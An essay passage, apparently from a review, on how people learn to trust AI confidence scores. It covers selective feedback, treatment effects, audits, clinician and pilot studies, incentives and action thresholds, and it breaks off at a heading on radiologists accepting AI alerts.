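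People who overrate themselves can misjudge an AI if they rate it by how often it agrees with them. Suppose the moderator who is right on 80% of posts works with the AI that is right on 90%. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 posts. If she assumes that she is right each time, she will count 26 errors by the AI and conclude that it is less accurate than she is. In fact, the AI is right in 18 of those 26 disagreements. It makes ten errors in all, and she misses two of them because she makes the same mistake.

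Agreement can also make an AI look better than it is. In the earlier example of a moderator and an AI that are each right about 80 posts in 100, shared errors raised their agreement from 68 posts to 84, although the AI was no more accurate. Agreement can rise too if the moderator sees the AI's answer before forming her own view, because she may drift towards it. The agreement then reflects only how persuasive she found the answer. Someone who always accepts an AI's output will agree with it every time, however accurate it is.

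A moderator who can only check how often she agrees with the AI also can't tell whether its confidence score predicts its errors, however many posts she reads. Suppose that outputs marked 90% are right 90% of the time and outputs marked 60% are right 60% of the time, while she is right about 80% of the posts in each group. She will agree with 74% of the high-scoring outputs and 56% of the low-scoring ones, and may rightly conclude that the score is informative. But she would see the same agreement rates if the AI were right 80% of the time at both scores and the low scores happened to fall on posts she found harder, so that she was right about 90% of the high-scoring posts and 60% of the low-scoring ones. The score would then be useless as a guide to the AI's errors.

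## What happens when the decision determines which outcomes are seen?

Many people who work with AI scores learn outcomes, but mostly for the cases they acted on. A fraud analyst finds out whether an alert was correct only if she opens it. Acting can also change the outcome. For example, a doctor who treats a patient after an alarm may prevent what the alarm predicted. Standard cue-learning experiments exclude both complications, because participants see the number on the back of the card whatever they answer, and their answer doesn't change it.

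### The frauds that stay hidden

Suppose a program sends an analyst 1,000 alerts. Fraud accounts for 120 of the 200 alerts with a high score and 80 of the 800 with a low score. She has time to open only the high-scoring alerts, so she finds 120 frauds and 80 false alarms, and never sees the 80 frauds among the low-scoring alerts.

She can still learn something about the score. If the program shows "90%" on those 200 alerts, she will discover that 60% would be nearer the truth. But she can't learn whether high-scoring alerts are any more likely to be fraud than low-scoring ones, because her experience would be the same in all three of these cases:

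| Frauds among the 800 low-scoring alerts | What the analyst sees | Frauds she misses | Fraud rate at high and low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 frauds in 200 alerts | 0 | 60% and 0% |
| 80 | 120 frauds in 200 alerts | 80 | 60% and 10% |
| 480 | 120 frauds in 200 alerts | 480 | 60% and 60% |

In the last row, the score is uninformative. Handling another 10,000 alerts the same way would make her 60% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show her which row describes her situation.

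She may do no better by opening low-scoring alerts that look suspicious to her. If she opens 40 and 20 turn out to be fraud, low scores will seem almost as dangerous as high ones, with a fraud rate of 50% against 60%, even though the true rate at low scores is 10%. Her sample reflects her skill at picking suspicious alerts as well as the score.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample. This makes it hard for developers to evaluate a program that predicts who will fail to appear. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes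 the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision system it is supposed to improve.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for missing data often fail here, even if the data record everything that influenced the decisions. For example, one common correction gives a known outcome more weight the less likely it was to become known. If the analyst had opened a random half of the low-scoring alerts, each opened alert would count twice. She opened none, so there are no outcomes to weight and the correction cannot produce an estimate for those alerts.

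### Which mistaken beliefs last

People who see outcomes only for the options they choose can learn that they have overrated an option, but they may never learn that they have underrated one. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never find out that the experience was unusual. Suppose that alerts scored between 70% and 79% are fraud 60% of the time, and that analysts stop opening them if the first three are false alarms. About six analysts in 100 will stop because of bad luck and get no further evidence about such alerts. An analyst who overestimates how often these alerts are fraud will keep opening them and learn that the rate is lower.

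When people learn outcomes only for the AI outputs they check, excessive trust persists because it keeps them from seeing the errors that would correct it. The moderator with the overconfident system, for example, lets an output through unchecked if she thinks it is at least 80% likely to be right. If she starts by taking the scores of 95% and 85% at face value, she will check nothing and see none of the 50 errors in 200 outputs. A colleague who starts out suspicious of the system will check the outputs and learn that only those marked 85% need checking, because only 60% of them are right.

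Seeing outcomes only after certain decisions is a more serious limit than having too few cases. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct an overconfident score because they saw the outcome even when they had accepted the AI's answer. If they had seen outcomes only after rejecting an answer, those who trusted the AI most would have had the least chance to learn.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) argue in *Behavioral Decision Theory* that whether experience removes poor ways of judging depends on people's ability to learn, and that harmful habits can persist where learning fails. Their 1978 model of how people maintain confidence in their own judgment includes the frequency and importance of successes and failures. Successes can be frequent even if the judgment is worthless. Suppose that 90% of a bank's applicants would repay a loan, and that a loan officer approves 500 of 1,000 applicants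 using a score unrelated to repayment. About 450 of those approved will repay, so the officer sees about nine successes for every failure. She never sees that about 450 of the people she turned down would have repaid too.

How well selective feedback hides that a score is worthless therefore depends on how common the predicted outcome is. Only 20% of the analyst's alerts are fraud, so if she used a worthless score to pick 200 alerts, about 40 would be fraud, and she might well notice that the score was useless.

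### An alarm that prevents what it predicts

In the second mechanism, people see the outcome of every case they act on, but their action has altered it. Suppose that a hospital's program flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. The staff treat all 100, and treatment saves half of those who would have deteriorated. Only 20 then deteriorate, so a sound alert looks right in 20% of cases instead of 40%. If p is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate untreated, t the share whom the staff treat and e the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents, then:

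apparent accuracy = p · (1 − t · e)

The formula assumes staff choose whom to treat without regard to who would deteriorate. It implies that the better the treatment works, the worse the alert appears. The effect on discrimination can be even more misleading. In the next table, unflagged patients get no special treatment, and 20% of them deteriorate.

| Deteriorations that treatment prevents | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | How the alert looks |
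|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | Informative |
| Half | 20% | 20% | Worthless |
| Three quarters | 10% | 20% | Reversed |

A nurse who learned from these outcomes as efficiently as the best laboratory participants would conclude that the alert was useless, or that it marked the safer patients. Suppose she then treated only half of the flagged patients. If the treatment prevents half of deteriorations, the share of flagged patients who deteriorated would rise from 20% to 30%. The alert would look better because more patients had deteriorated.

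Actions can also make a prediction come true. In an extreme case, a New York physician spread typhoid while diagnosing it. The medical author Lewis Thomas, who told the story in 1983, called him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, the cook known for spreading the disease. More experience could only have strengthened the physician's belief in his method, because every patient he infected seemed to confirm it.

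In a milder version of this problem, the decision changes what is recorded but not what people do. Suppose that 20 in every 100 clients of a benefits office break a rule, whatever their risk score. Caseworkers examine high-scoring clients closely and find all 20 rule-breakers in every 100. They check the other clients routinely and find only ten in every 100. High-scoring clients then seem twice as likely to break the rule, even though the score is worthless as a predictor.

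Hogarth and colleagues describe such treatment effects but do not test how people learn under them, so it is uncertain how often these effects would mislead nurses or caseworkers. A nurse knows that she gave the treatment and may allow for its effect. To do so accurately, she would need to know how many of her patients it had saved, and she cannot learn that from any single patient's recovery.

### How people fill the gaps

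Psychologists have studied missing outcomes more thoroughly than altered ones, and the results are more encouraging than the arithmetic might suggest. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that people who learned a simple decision task from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They seemed to have reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task, rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw.

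One idea is that people treat an unseen case as if it had turned out the way they expected. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback* (2010) tested this in three experiments. In some conditions, the participant's decision determined whether the outcome appeared. In others, the outcome itself determined whether it appeared, as when a moderator hears about a post only if someone complains. The researchers used a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and compared several accounts of what people store after a trial without feedback. The data supported the account in which people store the outcome they think most likely.

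In the fraud example, assuming the most likely outcome whenever the real one is unseen can preserve good decisions and still distort beliefs. The most likely outcome of a low-scoring alert is "not fraud", so an analyst who does this will remember 800 harmless alerts.

| How the analyst treats unopened alerts | Fraud rate she infers at low scores | Fraud rate she infers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | No basis for an estimate | 60% |
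| Fills in "not fraud" each time | 0% | 12% |
| Learns every outcome | 10% | 20% |

Filling in the missing outcomes gives her a much more accurate overall rate than ignoring them would, and she is right to keep opening the high-scoring alerts first. But she now believes that the low-scoring alerts contain no fraud. If the score were worthless and 480 of the low-scoring alerts were fraud, she would still fill in "not fraud", and her imagined outcomes would seem to confirm the score.

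*Living and Learning* (2012) reports two experiments in which participants made this kind of mistake in a recruitment task. They chose among job applicants and could not find out how suitable the rejected ones were. When the task was to perform well, they selected fewer applicants and kept their incorrect initial beliefs. When the task emphasised learning, they selected more applicants and revised those beliefs. They also tended to assume that rejected applicants were unsuitable, so those who selected fewer came to think that fewer were suitable. Rewarding an analyst only for the share of opened alerts that turn out to be fraud may discourage her from learning in much the same way.

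People who hold such wrong beliefs can also be too confident in them. In *When do those who know more also know more about how much*, Fischer and Budescu (2005) had 90 people make 1,200 decisions about categories. They used three base rates (how common a category is) and three forms of the task, called screening, discrimination and classification. In the discrimination form, people learned quickly and their confidence closely matched their performance. In the classification form, which gave detailed feedback, the match improved slowly and steadily. Screening, the form most like an analyst's work, tended to make people overconfident. The three forms also presented information differently, so missing outcomes may not fully explain the results.

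### Learning with half the outcomes missing

The best evidence that people can still learn from selective feedback comes from tasks with several cues, like those in older cue-learning research. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared full feedback with conditional feedback, in which people learned an outcome only after a positive decision, such as hiring an applicant. The base rate of positive outcomes was 20%, 50% or 80%. People performed best with full feedback, but the difference was small after 300 trials.

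At base rates of 50% and 80%, people with conditional feedback made fewer positive decisions than people with full feedback. This fits the fraud example, since someone who sees her false alarms but not her misses has reason to become more cautious about acting. It also fits the idea that people assume that everyone they reject was unsuitable, although Stewart and colleagues found only partial support for that. People in a third condition, partial feedback, did nearly as well as those with full feedback at these base rates and did not show the same shortage of positive decisions. This suggests that it does more harm when the decision determines which outcomes are missing than when people simply see fewer outcomes.

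The results were different at a base rate of 20%, the rate used in the fraud example. People with conditional feedback eventually made about as many positive decisions as those with full feedback, but took longer to do so. People with partial feedback were also slow, and seemed to be still learning after 500 trials.

A later experiment used an imaginary airport checkpoint, where participants with conditional feedback learned whether a passenger was a threat only if they searched him. *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (2018) reports that full feedback again led to better decisions, "but not by much". Making the cues less informative worsened both judgments and decisions. At the lowest base rate, 10%, people with conditional feedback searched more passengers than people with full feedback. They seem to have explored, perhaps because they would otherwise have learned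 very little.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that selective feedback prevents learning. To overcome it, though, people need to be able to collect outcomes across the whole range of cues, as these participants could by searching any passenger they liked. An analyst whose employer sends her only the alerts above a certain score can't do this. People can also make good decisions without knowing what the unseen cases are like. An analyst who wrongly believes that no low-scoring alert is fraud will still choose well which alerts to open first, but she will misjudge whether the team needs more staff to check the rest.

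### Finding out what happened to the rest

An employer can fill some of the gaps with random audits, in which someone investigates a random sample of the cases that nobody acted on. If the analyst opened 50 of the 800 low-scoring alerts at random, she would find about five frauds. Each audited alert represents 16, so she would estimate about 80 frauds in all. This estimate is rough, because by chance she might easily find anywhere from one fraud to nine, which would put her estimate anywhere from 16 to 144. By the formula used earlier for the number of cases, she would need about 185 audits to tell a fraud rate of 10% from one of 5%. She would need far fewer to detect a worthless score. Ten random alerts would contain about six frauds if low-scoring alerts were as likely to be fraud as high-scoring ones, and about one if the rate were 10%.

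An analyst who handles ten alerts a day needs five working days for the audit of 50 alerts. If she has no time to spare, she must leave other alerts unopened. If she skipped 50 of the 200 high-scoring alerts at random, she would miss about 30 frauds and find five through the audit, so about 25 more frauds would go undetected. That number would probably be smaller if she skipped the lowest-scoring of the 200 instead.

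Audits take even less effort when they only involve checking an AI's output. If the moderator with the overconfident system checked a random 20 of the 200 outputs she would otherwise let through, about ten would be marked 85%. Around four of those ten would be wrong, instead of the one or two expected if the score were accurate.

In other kinds of work, an audit exposes someone to harm. A bank would have to lend to randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent $1,000 each to 100 such people and 30 repaid nothing, it would lose $30,000 before counting interest from the others. A hospital would have to withhold treatment from flagged patients. In the earlier example, withholding it from a random 50 of the 100 would cause about ten more patients to deteriorate, which few hospitals would accept to learn about an alert.

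The hospital could instead run the program silently before introducing it, recording the alerts without showing them to staff. This would show how flagged patients fare under ordinary care, but some might miss a treatment that the alert would have prompted. The hospital could also correct the results for the effect of treatment, using estimates from clinical trials. If 20% of treated patients deteriorate and treatment prevents half of deteriorations, 40% would have deteriorated without it. The accuracy of this correction depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. The corrected figure would be 29% if treatment prevents 30% of deteriorations, and 67% if it prevents 70%.

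Second readings avoid experimenting on anyone. A colleague judges a sample of cases again, without seeing the AI's score or the first decision. This takes the colleague's time and provides another opinion, not the actual outcome. When an event is rare, even a good second reader can overestimate how common it is. For example, if she correctly classifies 95% of fraudulent alerts and 95% of harmless ones, and reads 100 low-scoring alerts of which ten are fraud, she will identify nine or ten of the frauds but also mistake four or five harmless alerts for fraud. She would then estimate the fraud rate at about 14% instead of 10%.

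Following up declined cases means finding out later what happened to them. A bank might learn whether the people it refused repaid another lender, and a fraud team might match customer complaints to alerts it closed. Someone has to trace the cases, often with access to personal data held elsewhere, and wait for the outcomes. The results can be selective too. If only half of fraud victims complain, 40 of the 80 hidden frauds will come to light, and a team that counts silence as "no fraud" will estimate the fraud rate at low scores as 5%. Similarly, the refused applicants who got a loan elsewhere are the ones another lender considered safe.

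Differences between colleagues' decisions reveal some of the missing outcomes at no extra risk. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which compares a program with human decision-makers by using differences in how lenient they are. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones, and 14 of those 80 fail to appear. The researcher has the program remove the ten defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, then counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear. If 11 did, the program would have done better than the stricter judge while releasing as many people. An analyst could learn in a similar way from a colleague who opens more alerts than she does, but neither would learn about alerts that everyone leaves closed.

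Users also need to see the new outcomes in the right proportions. An analyst who opens the 200 high-scoring alerts and audits 50 low-scoring ones will have found about 125 frauds in 250 alerts. If she goes by this experience, she will think that half of all alerts are fraud, when the true figure is 20%. Her employer could tell her the rate for each group separately, or let her practice on past cases in the same mix as at work. A set of 50 would need ten high-scoring alerts, six of them fraud, and 40 low-scoring ones, four of them fraud. Hogarth and colleagues report some success with a related method. After people watched a series of simulated outcomes for probability problems that most people get wrong, their answers became quite accurate.

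## Do professionals with much at stake learn as laboratory participants do?

An employer who lets an analyst practise on past alerts assumes that she will learn from them much as students learn in a laboratory. Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers whose mistakes had little consequence. A radiologist has years of training, and her mistakes can kill patients. Either difference might change how people learn how reliable a cue is. High stakes might also change how people use what they have learned, which an observer could easily mistake for a failure to learn.

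### Cue learning and pilot training

Matton, Raufaste and Vautier (2013), in *External validity of individual differences in multiple cue probability learning*, followed people from a cue-learning task into demanding training. In 2006, 2007 and 2010, applicants to a French school for airline pilots did the task along with their entrance tests. They predicted the height of a bar on a screen from the heights of two others. The correct height rose with one and fell with the other. In 2007 and 2010, applicants also saw a third bar, which was almost useless for the prediction. A small random error limited the best possible achievement to about .96. Applicants saw the correct height after each of 60 trials and had 10 or 15 minutes for the whole task.

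The school did not use the results to select trainees, but the applicants did not know that. They were competing for free training that costs about €250,000 per person, and only 132 of the 1,669 got in. The task also shows, then, how people learn cues when they believe much depends on it. On average, they learned. With two bars, achievement rose from .42 over the first 20 scored trials to .73 over the last 20. With the useless bar added, it rose from .31 to .52 in one year and from .33 to .59 in the other. Young adults did better in similar laboratory tasks that Matton and colleagues cite, but those participants had 150 trials and no time limit, so the comparison doesn't show that high stakes impaired the applicants' learning.

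Over the next three years, 40 of the 132 trainees needed extra flying hours or had to leave the course. The table divides the trainees into four equal groups by their achievement at the end of the cue-learning task.

| Final achievement | Trainees | Share with training difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| −.32 to .48 | 33 | 45% |
| .48 to .73 | 33 | 27% |
| .73 to .84 | 33 | 24% |
| .84 to .97 | 33 | 24% |

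Matton and colleagues used this pattern to choose a cutoff of .50. Sixteen of the 36 trainees below it (44%) had difficulties, compared with 24 of the 96 above it (25%). The difference is statistically significant (p = .03), and scores on the school's other ability tests do not explain it.

This is weak evidence, though. Choosing a cutoff after seeing where difficulties become rarer makes a chance difference more likely to look real. When the researchers used the achievement scores instead of groups, the relation with training difficulties was not significant (p = .19). If one of the 16 poor learners with difficulties had avoided them, the p-value for the cutoff would have been about .06. The task would also be a bad way to identify which trainees will have difficulties, since more than half of the poor learners had none, and 24 of the 40 trainees who had difficulties were good learners.

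Even a firm link would not show that people learn to fly in the same way as they learn about bars. A task can predict who struggles in training because both depend on something else. Matton and colleagues suggest that the stress of the entrance tests may have kept some applicants from thinking clearly, and such people might also do badly on check flights, however they had learned to fly. Trainee pilots also have an instructor who can explain a mistake, while the applicants saw only the right height. The study does suggest that differences between people in cue learning may exist in some form outside the laboratory. If so, some clinicians and analysts will take much longer than their colleagues to learn how reliable a score is.

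### Teaching physicians about sore throats

Researchers have tested feedback more directly with physicians, often using cases of sore throat. Streptococcal bacteria cause some sore throats, and a physician can estimate the chance of a strep infection from imperfect cues such as fever and swollen glands. A throat culture then shows whether the patient is infected.

*Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990) describes a programme for 11 experienced physicians in student health services. They attended a one-hour lecture, had three computer sessions of cognitive feedback, and got monthly reports of the percentage of throat cultures that were positive. They became better at predicting positive cultures in simulated patients. In *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Poses (1992) tried a similar combination with 14 experienced physicians and called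 it promising.

If a few sessions could improve these physicians' judgment, they had not learned everything they could from the cues in their years of practice. But the groups were very small, and the physicians received several kinds of teaching at once. The monthly reports alone might have corrected a general tendency to expect too many infections.

Cognitive feedback may help less with an AI score than with symptoms. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) reports three experiments in which the cues and outcomes were categories instead of quantities. Extra feedback helped if it let participants work out whether a cue pointed towards the outcome or away from it. Most users already expect a higher confidence score to mean that the AI is more likely to be right. They would need feedback on how much to rely on a particular score, and the experiments are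 less informative about that.

Better estimates may also fail to change decisions. In *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995) reanalysed data from a controlled trial at student health services in Pennsylvania and Nebraska. The Pennsylvania physicians had overestimated how likely their patients were to have a streptococcal infection, and training greatly reduced these overestimates. Yet they prescribed antibiotics to 90 of 225 patients (40%) after training, up from 100 of 290 (34.5%) before. The Nebraska physicians, who heard only a standard lecture, changed neither their estimates nor their prescribing much.

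The increase in prescribing could easily be due to chance. If each patient counts as an independent case, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 14. But they make a large fall unlikely, and one might expect a large fall if the physicians had been prescribing according to their estimates. The relation between patients' symptoms and the physicians' treatment decisions also changed little. The physicians seem to have learned to give better probabilities while treating the same kinds of patients as before. A moderator could likewise learn that "90%" means 80% and go on handling posts as before.

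Reminding physicians to use a score does not clearly change their prescribing either. *Effect on Antibiotic Prescribing of Repeated Clinical Prompts* reports a trial in which some family physicians got repeated prompts to use a scoring method for sore throats. Among the 621 patients analyzed, the prompts had no significant effect on unnecessary antibiotic use. However, the trial was too small to rule out a reduction of as much as 58%, and the control physicians had also received information about the method.

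These physicians had several kinds of help. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested outcome feedback alone. Sixty-nine residents training as general practitioners in Rotterdam diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. About half saw the correct diagnosis after each case. The residents scored about 42% for accuracy and were somewhat overconfident on average. Seeing the correct diagnoses did not significantly improve the match between their confidence and their accuracy.

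| | Average confidence without feedback | Average confidence with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Feedback seems to have lowered residents' confidence mainly in their correct diagnoses. Residents who got feedback were significantly more underconfident about these, though Kuhn and colleagues looked for this only after the main analysis. They suggest that seeing their mistakes made residents more cautious about every case. The novices who judged blood cells also learned how cautious to be overall, but not which cells called for caution.

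An earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved doctors' calibration. Its cases were easy, so participants could have become better calibrated just by becoming highly confident about every case. Kuhn and colleagues' cases were harder, and a constant level of confidence would have been wrong for many of them. The residents also had only 12 cases to learn from, each with a different condition. They were judging their own diagnoses instead of an AI's, and nothing depended on their answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that medical training does not guarantee learning from outcomes, but it doesn't show how high stakes affect learning.

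### What years of practice teach

These results fit Brehmer's 1980 argument that it is a mistake to expect people's judgment to improve with experience, because an outcome does not reveal the rule that produced it. He argued that learners have to form hypotheses and test them against the cases they see. He thought they look for rules that always work, which a task with random error doesn't have. When they find none, they tend to conclude that there is no rule, instead of considering one that works most of the time.

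Experienced nurses may also weigh cues badly. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* found that how nurses used patients' signs did not match how well those signs predict acute deterioration. The study recommends that nurses pay more attention to breathing rate, consciousness and blood pressure.

Professionals also differ in how they respond to successes and failures. Downar, Bhatt and Montague (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Effective Learning in Experienced Medical Decision-Makers*, asked 35 experienced physicians to choose between two treatments for a series of virtual patients. They fitted a learning model to each physician's choices, as Li and Steyvers did with their participants. The physicians who did well changed their beliefs only a little after each outcome, and by similar amounts after successes and failures. Those who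 did badly changed their beliefs a lot, and much more after successes than after failures.

A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a belief. Suppose that a treatment works half the time. After each success, a physician moves her belief that it will work halfway towards 100%, but after each failure she moves it only a tenth of the way towards zero. In the long run, her belief will average about 83%. If she reacted equally to successes and failures, it would average 50%. Someone who similarly learned more from an AI's successes than from its errors would come to trust it too much, even with perfect feedback. Li and Steyvers's participants did not show this bias when they used an overconfident score, since their baseline trust changed more after the AI's errors than after its successes.

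An AI confidence score removes part of the difficulty Brehmer described, because users start with a hypothesis about the score and can tell from a figure of 87% that some such outputs will be wrong. His argument applies better to the harder task of discovering when the score is unreliable. A moderator who suspects that it is unreliable for sarcasm has to form that hypothesis herself, and she will see it contradicted every time the AI gets a sarcastic post right.

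Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals who judge probabilities well. The US National Weather Service has published the chance of rain as a percentage since the 1960s. In the 1970s, Murphy and Winkler found that these forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that when forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

Weather forecasters work with many cues and are still well calibrated, so complex material alone can't prevent good calibration. But they make hundreds of forecasts a year and learn the outcome of each within about a day, whether or not they predicted rain. Their forecasts also don't change the weather. Few people who work with AI scores have all these advantages. Forecasters can also draw on computer models and past records, so experience may not fully explain their calibration. And a wrong forecast of rain usually does little harm, so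 their success doesn't show how well people learn when the stakes are high.

### Effort and stress

High stakes might improve learning by making people try harder. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments that vary pay. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared no, low and higher performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often made people's results less variable. Introducing a small payment made a difference more often than raising a small payment to a large one.

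Pay can improve cue learning, because people predict better if they keep careful track of past trials. Pay also helps memory. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, participants remembered 55% of the words worth five cents each and 18% of the words worth one cent. High stakes could therefore help people who learn outcomes late, since they need to remember the case and its score until then. But if some cases have higher stakes than others, people may remember an unrepresentative set of cases. For example, a doctor may remember the AI error that harmed a patient and forget several that did no harm.

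People can't learn from outcomes they never see, however hard they try, although trying harder may lead them to look for those outcomes. A doctor who worries about a patient can phone the ward the next day, which laboratory participants have no need to do. Opportunity to learn may also matter more than motivation. In auction experiments, taking part in one earlier session improved people's bids about as much as a tenfold increase in pay.

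Trying harder can also make people worse at using a good predictor. In 1986 Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from grades which students had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants who were not paid for accuracy mostly used the formula and were right 66% of the time. Those who earned ten cents for each correct answer tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time. An AI's output resembles such a formula, so professionals who badly want to be right might override it too often. However, the two groups differed by only three percentage points, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many findings that incentives do harm are controversial and need replication.

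Hogarth and others found in 1991 that heavy penalties for inaccurate predictions made people experiment more in a task with two cues, and their overall performance got worse. Experimenting might have helped in a longer task if people learned from it. Professionals often can't experiment so freely, because each trial may involve a patient or a client.

Stress can make people perform worse even when they try very hard. Professional basketball players, for example, miss more free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. The comparison with AI scores is loose, because free throws are largely automatic, while learning how useful a cue is takes some deliberate thought. Matton and colleagues cite research in which stress led people to use simpler strategies, even when they were accustomed to complex ones.

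A simple strategy might be good enough for an ordinary confidence score, because "a higher number is better" is nearly right. Stress would probably do more harm with a reversed score. Matton and colleagues also describe a study by Rolison and others in which people with greater working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, learned better when some cues pointed down, but not when all the cues pointed up. If stress takes up working memory, it should mainly affect the harder task of learning when some cues point down, although none of these studies tested this with AI scores.

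Experiments on people working with AI have done little to settle how stakes affect learning. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed how researchers had paid online workers in 97 studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 88 papers that described the parts of the payment, 41 mentioned only a fixed sum. A participant on a fixed sum loses no money by being wrong and earns more per hour by answering quickly. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts they chose. Kaur and colleagues also point out that money may replace the decision's supposed stakes as participants' main motive.

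### Acting on a small chance

Stakes also affect how likely an event must be before it is worth acting on. Suppose a patient has pneumonia with probability p. If the doctor treats him, she risks a false alarm, which is a needless course of treatment. If she sends him home, she risks a miss. Each cost is the extra harm of that mistake compared with the right decision. Treating him has the lower expected cost if:

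(1 − p) · C(false alarm) < p · C(miss)

Solving for p gives the rule:

act if p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the chance of the event is above |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

The moderator who checks every output that is less than 80% likely to be right is following the third row. She checks whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, which makes sense if letting an error through is four times as bad as a needless check.

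When a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, a person may have to override a score she understands perfectly. Suppose a program marks 100 X-rays "no pneumonia, 95%", and the doctor knows from experience that this score is calibrated. About five of the patients have pneumonia. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, sending all 100 home does as much harm as 250 false alarms, while treating them all causes about 95. If those are her only choices, she should treat everyone, even though the AI is right about roughly 95 of them. In practice she could order another test, which would be worthwhile at an even lower probability of pneumonia if it did less harm than the treatment.

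A researcher who counted how often she followed the AI would find that she never did, and might wrongly conclude that she distrusted it or had not learned how reliable its score was. Many of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed judge people by whether they follow the AI when it is right, so they would be open to this mistake if one kind of error were that much worse than the other for their participants. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake. If wrongly removing a post is much worse than wrongly leaving one up, a moderator may go along with a program's "harmless, 60%" while knowing that the program is often wrong.

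The difference in harm between the two kinds of mistake also affects which faults in a score are worth learning about. With a threshold of 2%, the doctor would treat a patient whether his chance of pneumonia was 5% or 10%, but she would send him home at 1% and treat him at 3%. She therefore needs to know whether "no pneumonia, 99%" means 99% or 97%. Telling the two apart would take about 290 outcomes at that score, by the earlier formula for the number of cases, which is rough for rates this low.

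Clinicians describe treating patients on a small chance of disease. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician said that they often treat patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia." The threshold for treatment can also vary between patients. Some family physicians interviewed for *Coping with 'the grey area' of antibiotic prescribing* gave antibiotics more readily to patients with other illnesses, whom an untreated infection could harm more. A fixed cut-off on an AI score can't reflect such differences. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) note that medical recommendations increasingly rely on scores with arbitrary thresholds.

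Low thresholds don't adequately explain why the Pennsylvania physicians went on prescribing antibiotics after their estimates fell. A physician who treats anyone above 10% will still treat a patient whose estimated chance of infection falls from 50% to 25%. But these physicians left most patients untreated, so their thresholds cannot have been low enough to include everyone. If those thresholds had stayed fixed, a large drop in the estimates should have moved some patients from treatment to no treatment. The physicians may have lowered their thresholds along with their estimates, or they may always have decided from the symptoms without using a probability. The data fit both explanations. If the second is right, calibrating an AI's score would not change such a physician's decisions unless she also began to base them on probabilities.

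An error may also have different consequences for the person deciding than for the patient or the employer. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should treat patients whose probability of disease is above about 9%. But if she expects blame for misses and none for needless treatment, she may act as if a miss were 100 times as bad and treat everyone above about 1%. More experience with the score would not correct this, because she has not misread it. Her hospital would have to change how it assigns blame, or agree on a threshold with its doctors.

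Observers can't separate a person's beliefs from her threshold for acting by looking only at her decisions. Someone who treats a patient at a displayed 5% may think 5% is too high a risk to leave untreated, or that the program's "5%" really means 30%. If the score is calibrated, only the second view misreads it. Poses and colleagues could see that physicians' knowledge and treatment decisions had diverged because the physicians had recorded a probability for each patient as well as a decision. An employer could do the same for a sample of cases by asking users how likely the AI is to be right before they decide what to do.

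## What have clinicians learned from working with AI scores?

In August 2019, a large American hospital system began using an AI to look for blood clots in patients' lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) compares the AI's findings with radiologists' diagnoses over the next five years. That should be long enough for people to learn how far to trust an AI, if they learn this at work at all. The radiologists' decisions changed a great deal, mostly in the first two years, but it is much harder to tell whether learning caused the change.

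A blood clot in the lungs, or pulmonary embolism, kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those treated. When the AI detects a possible clot on a scan, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Radiologists could learn how often the alerts were right, which is close to what Li and Steyvers call baseline trust. But because the AI shows no confidence score, they could not learn whether alerts with higher scores were safer to accept.

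### Accepting more of the AI's alerts

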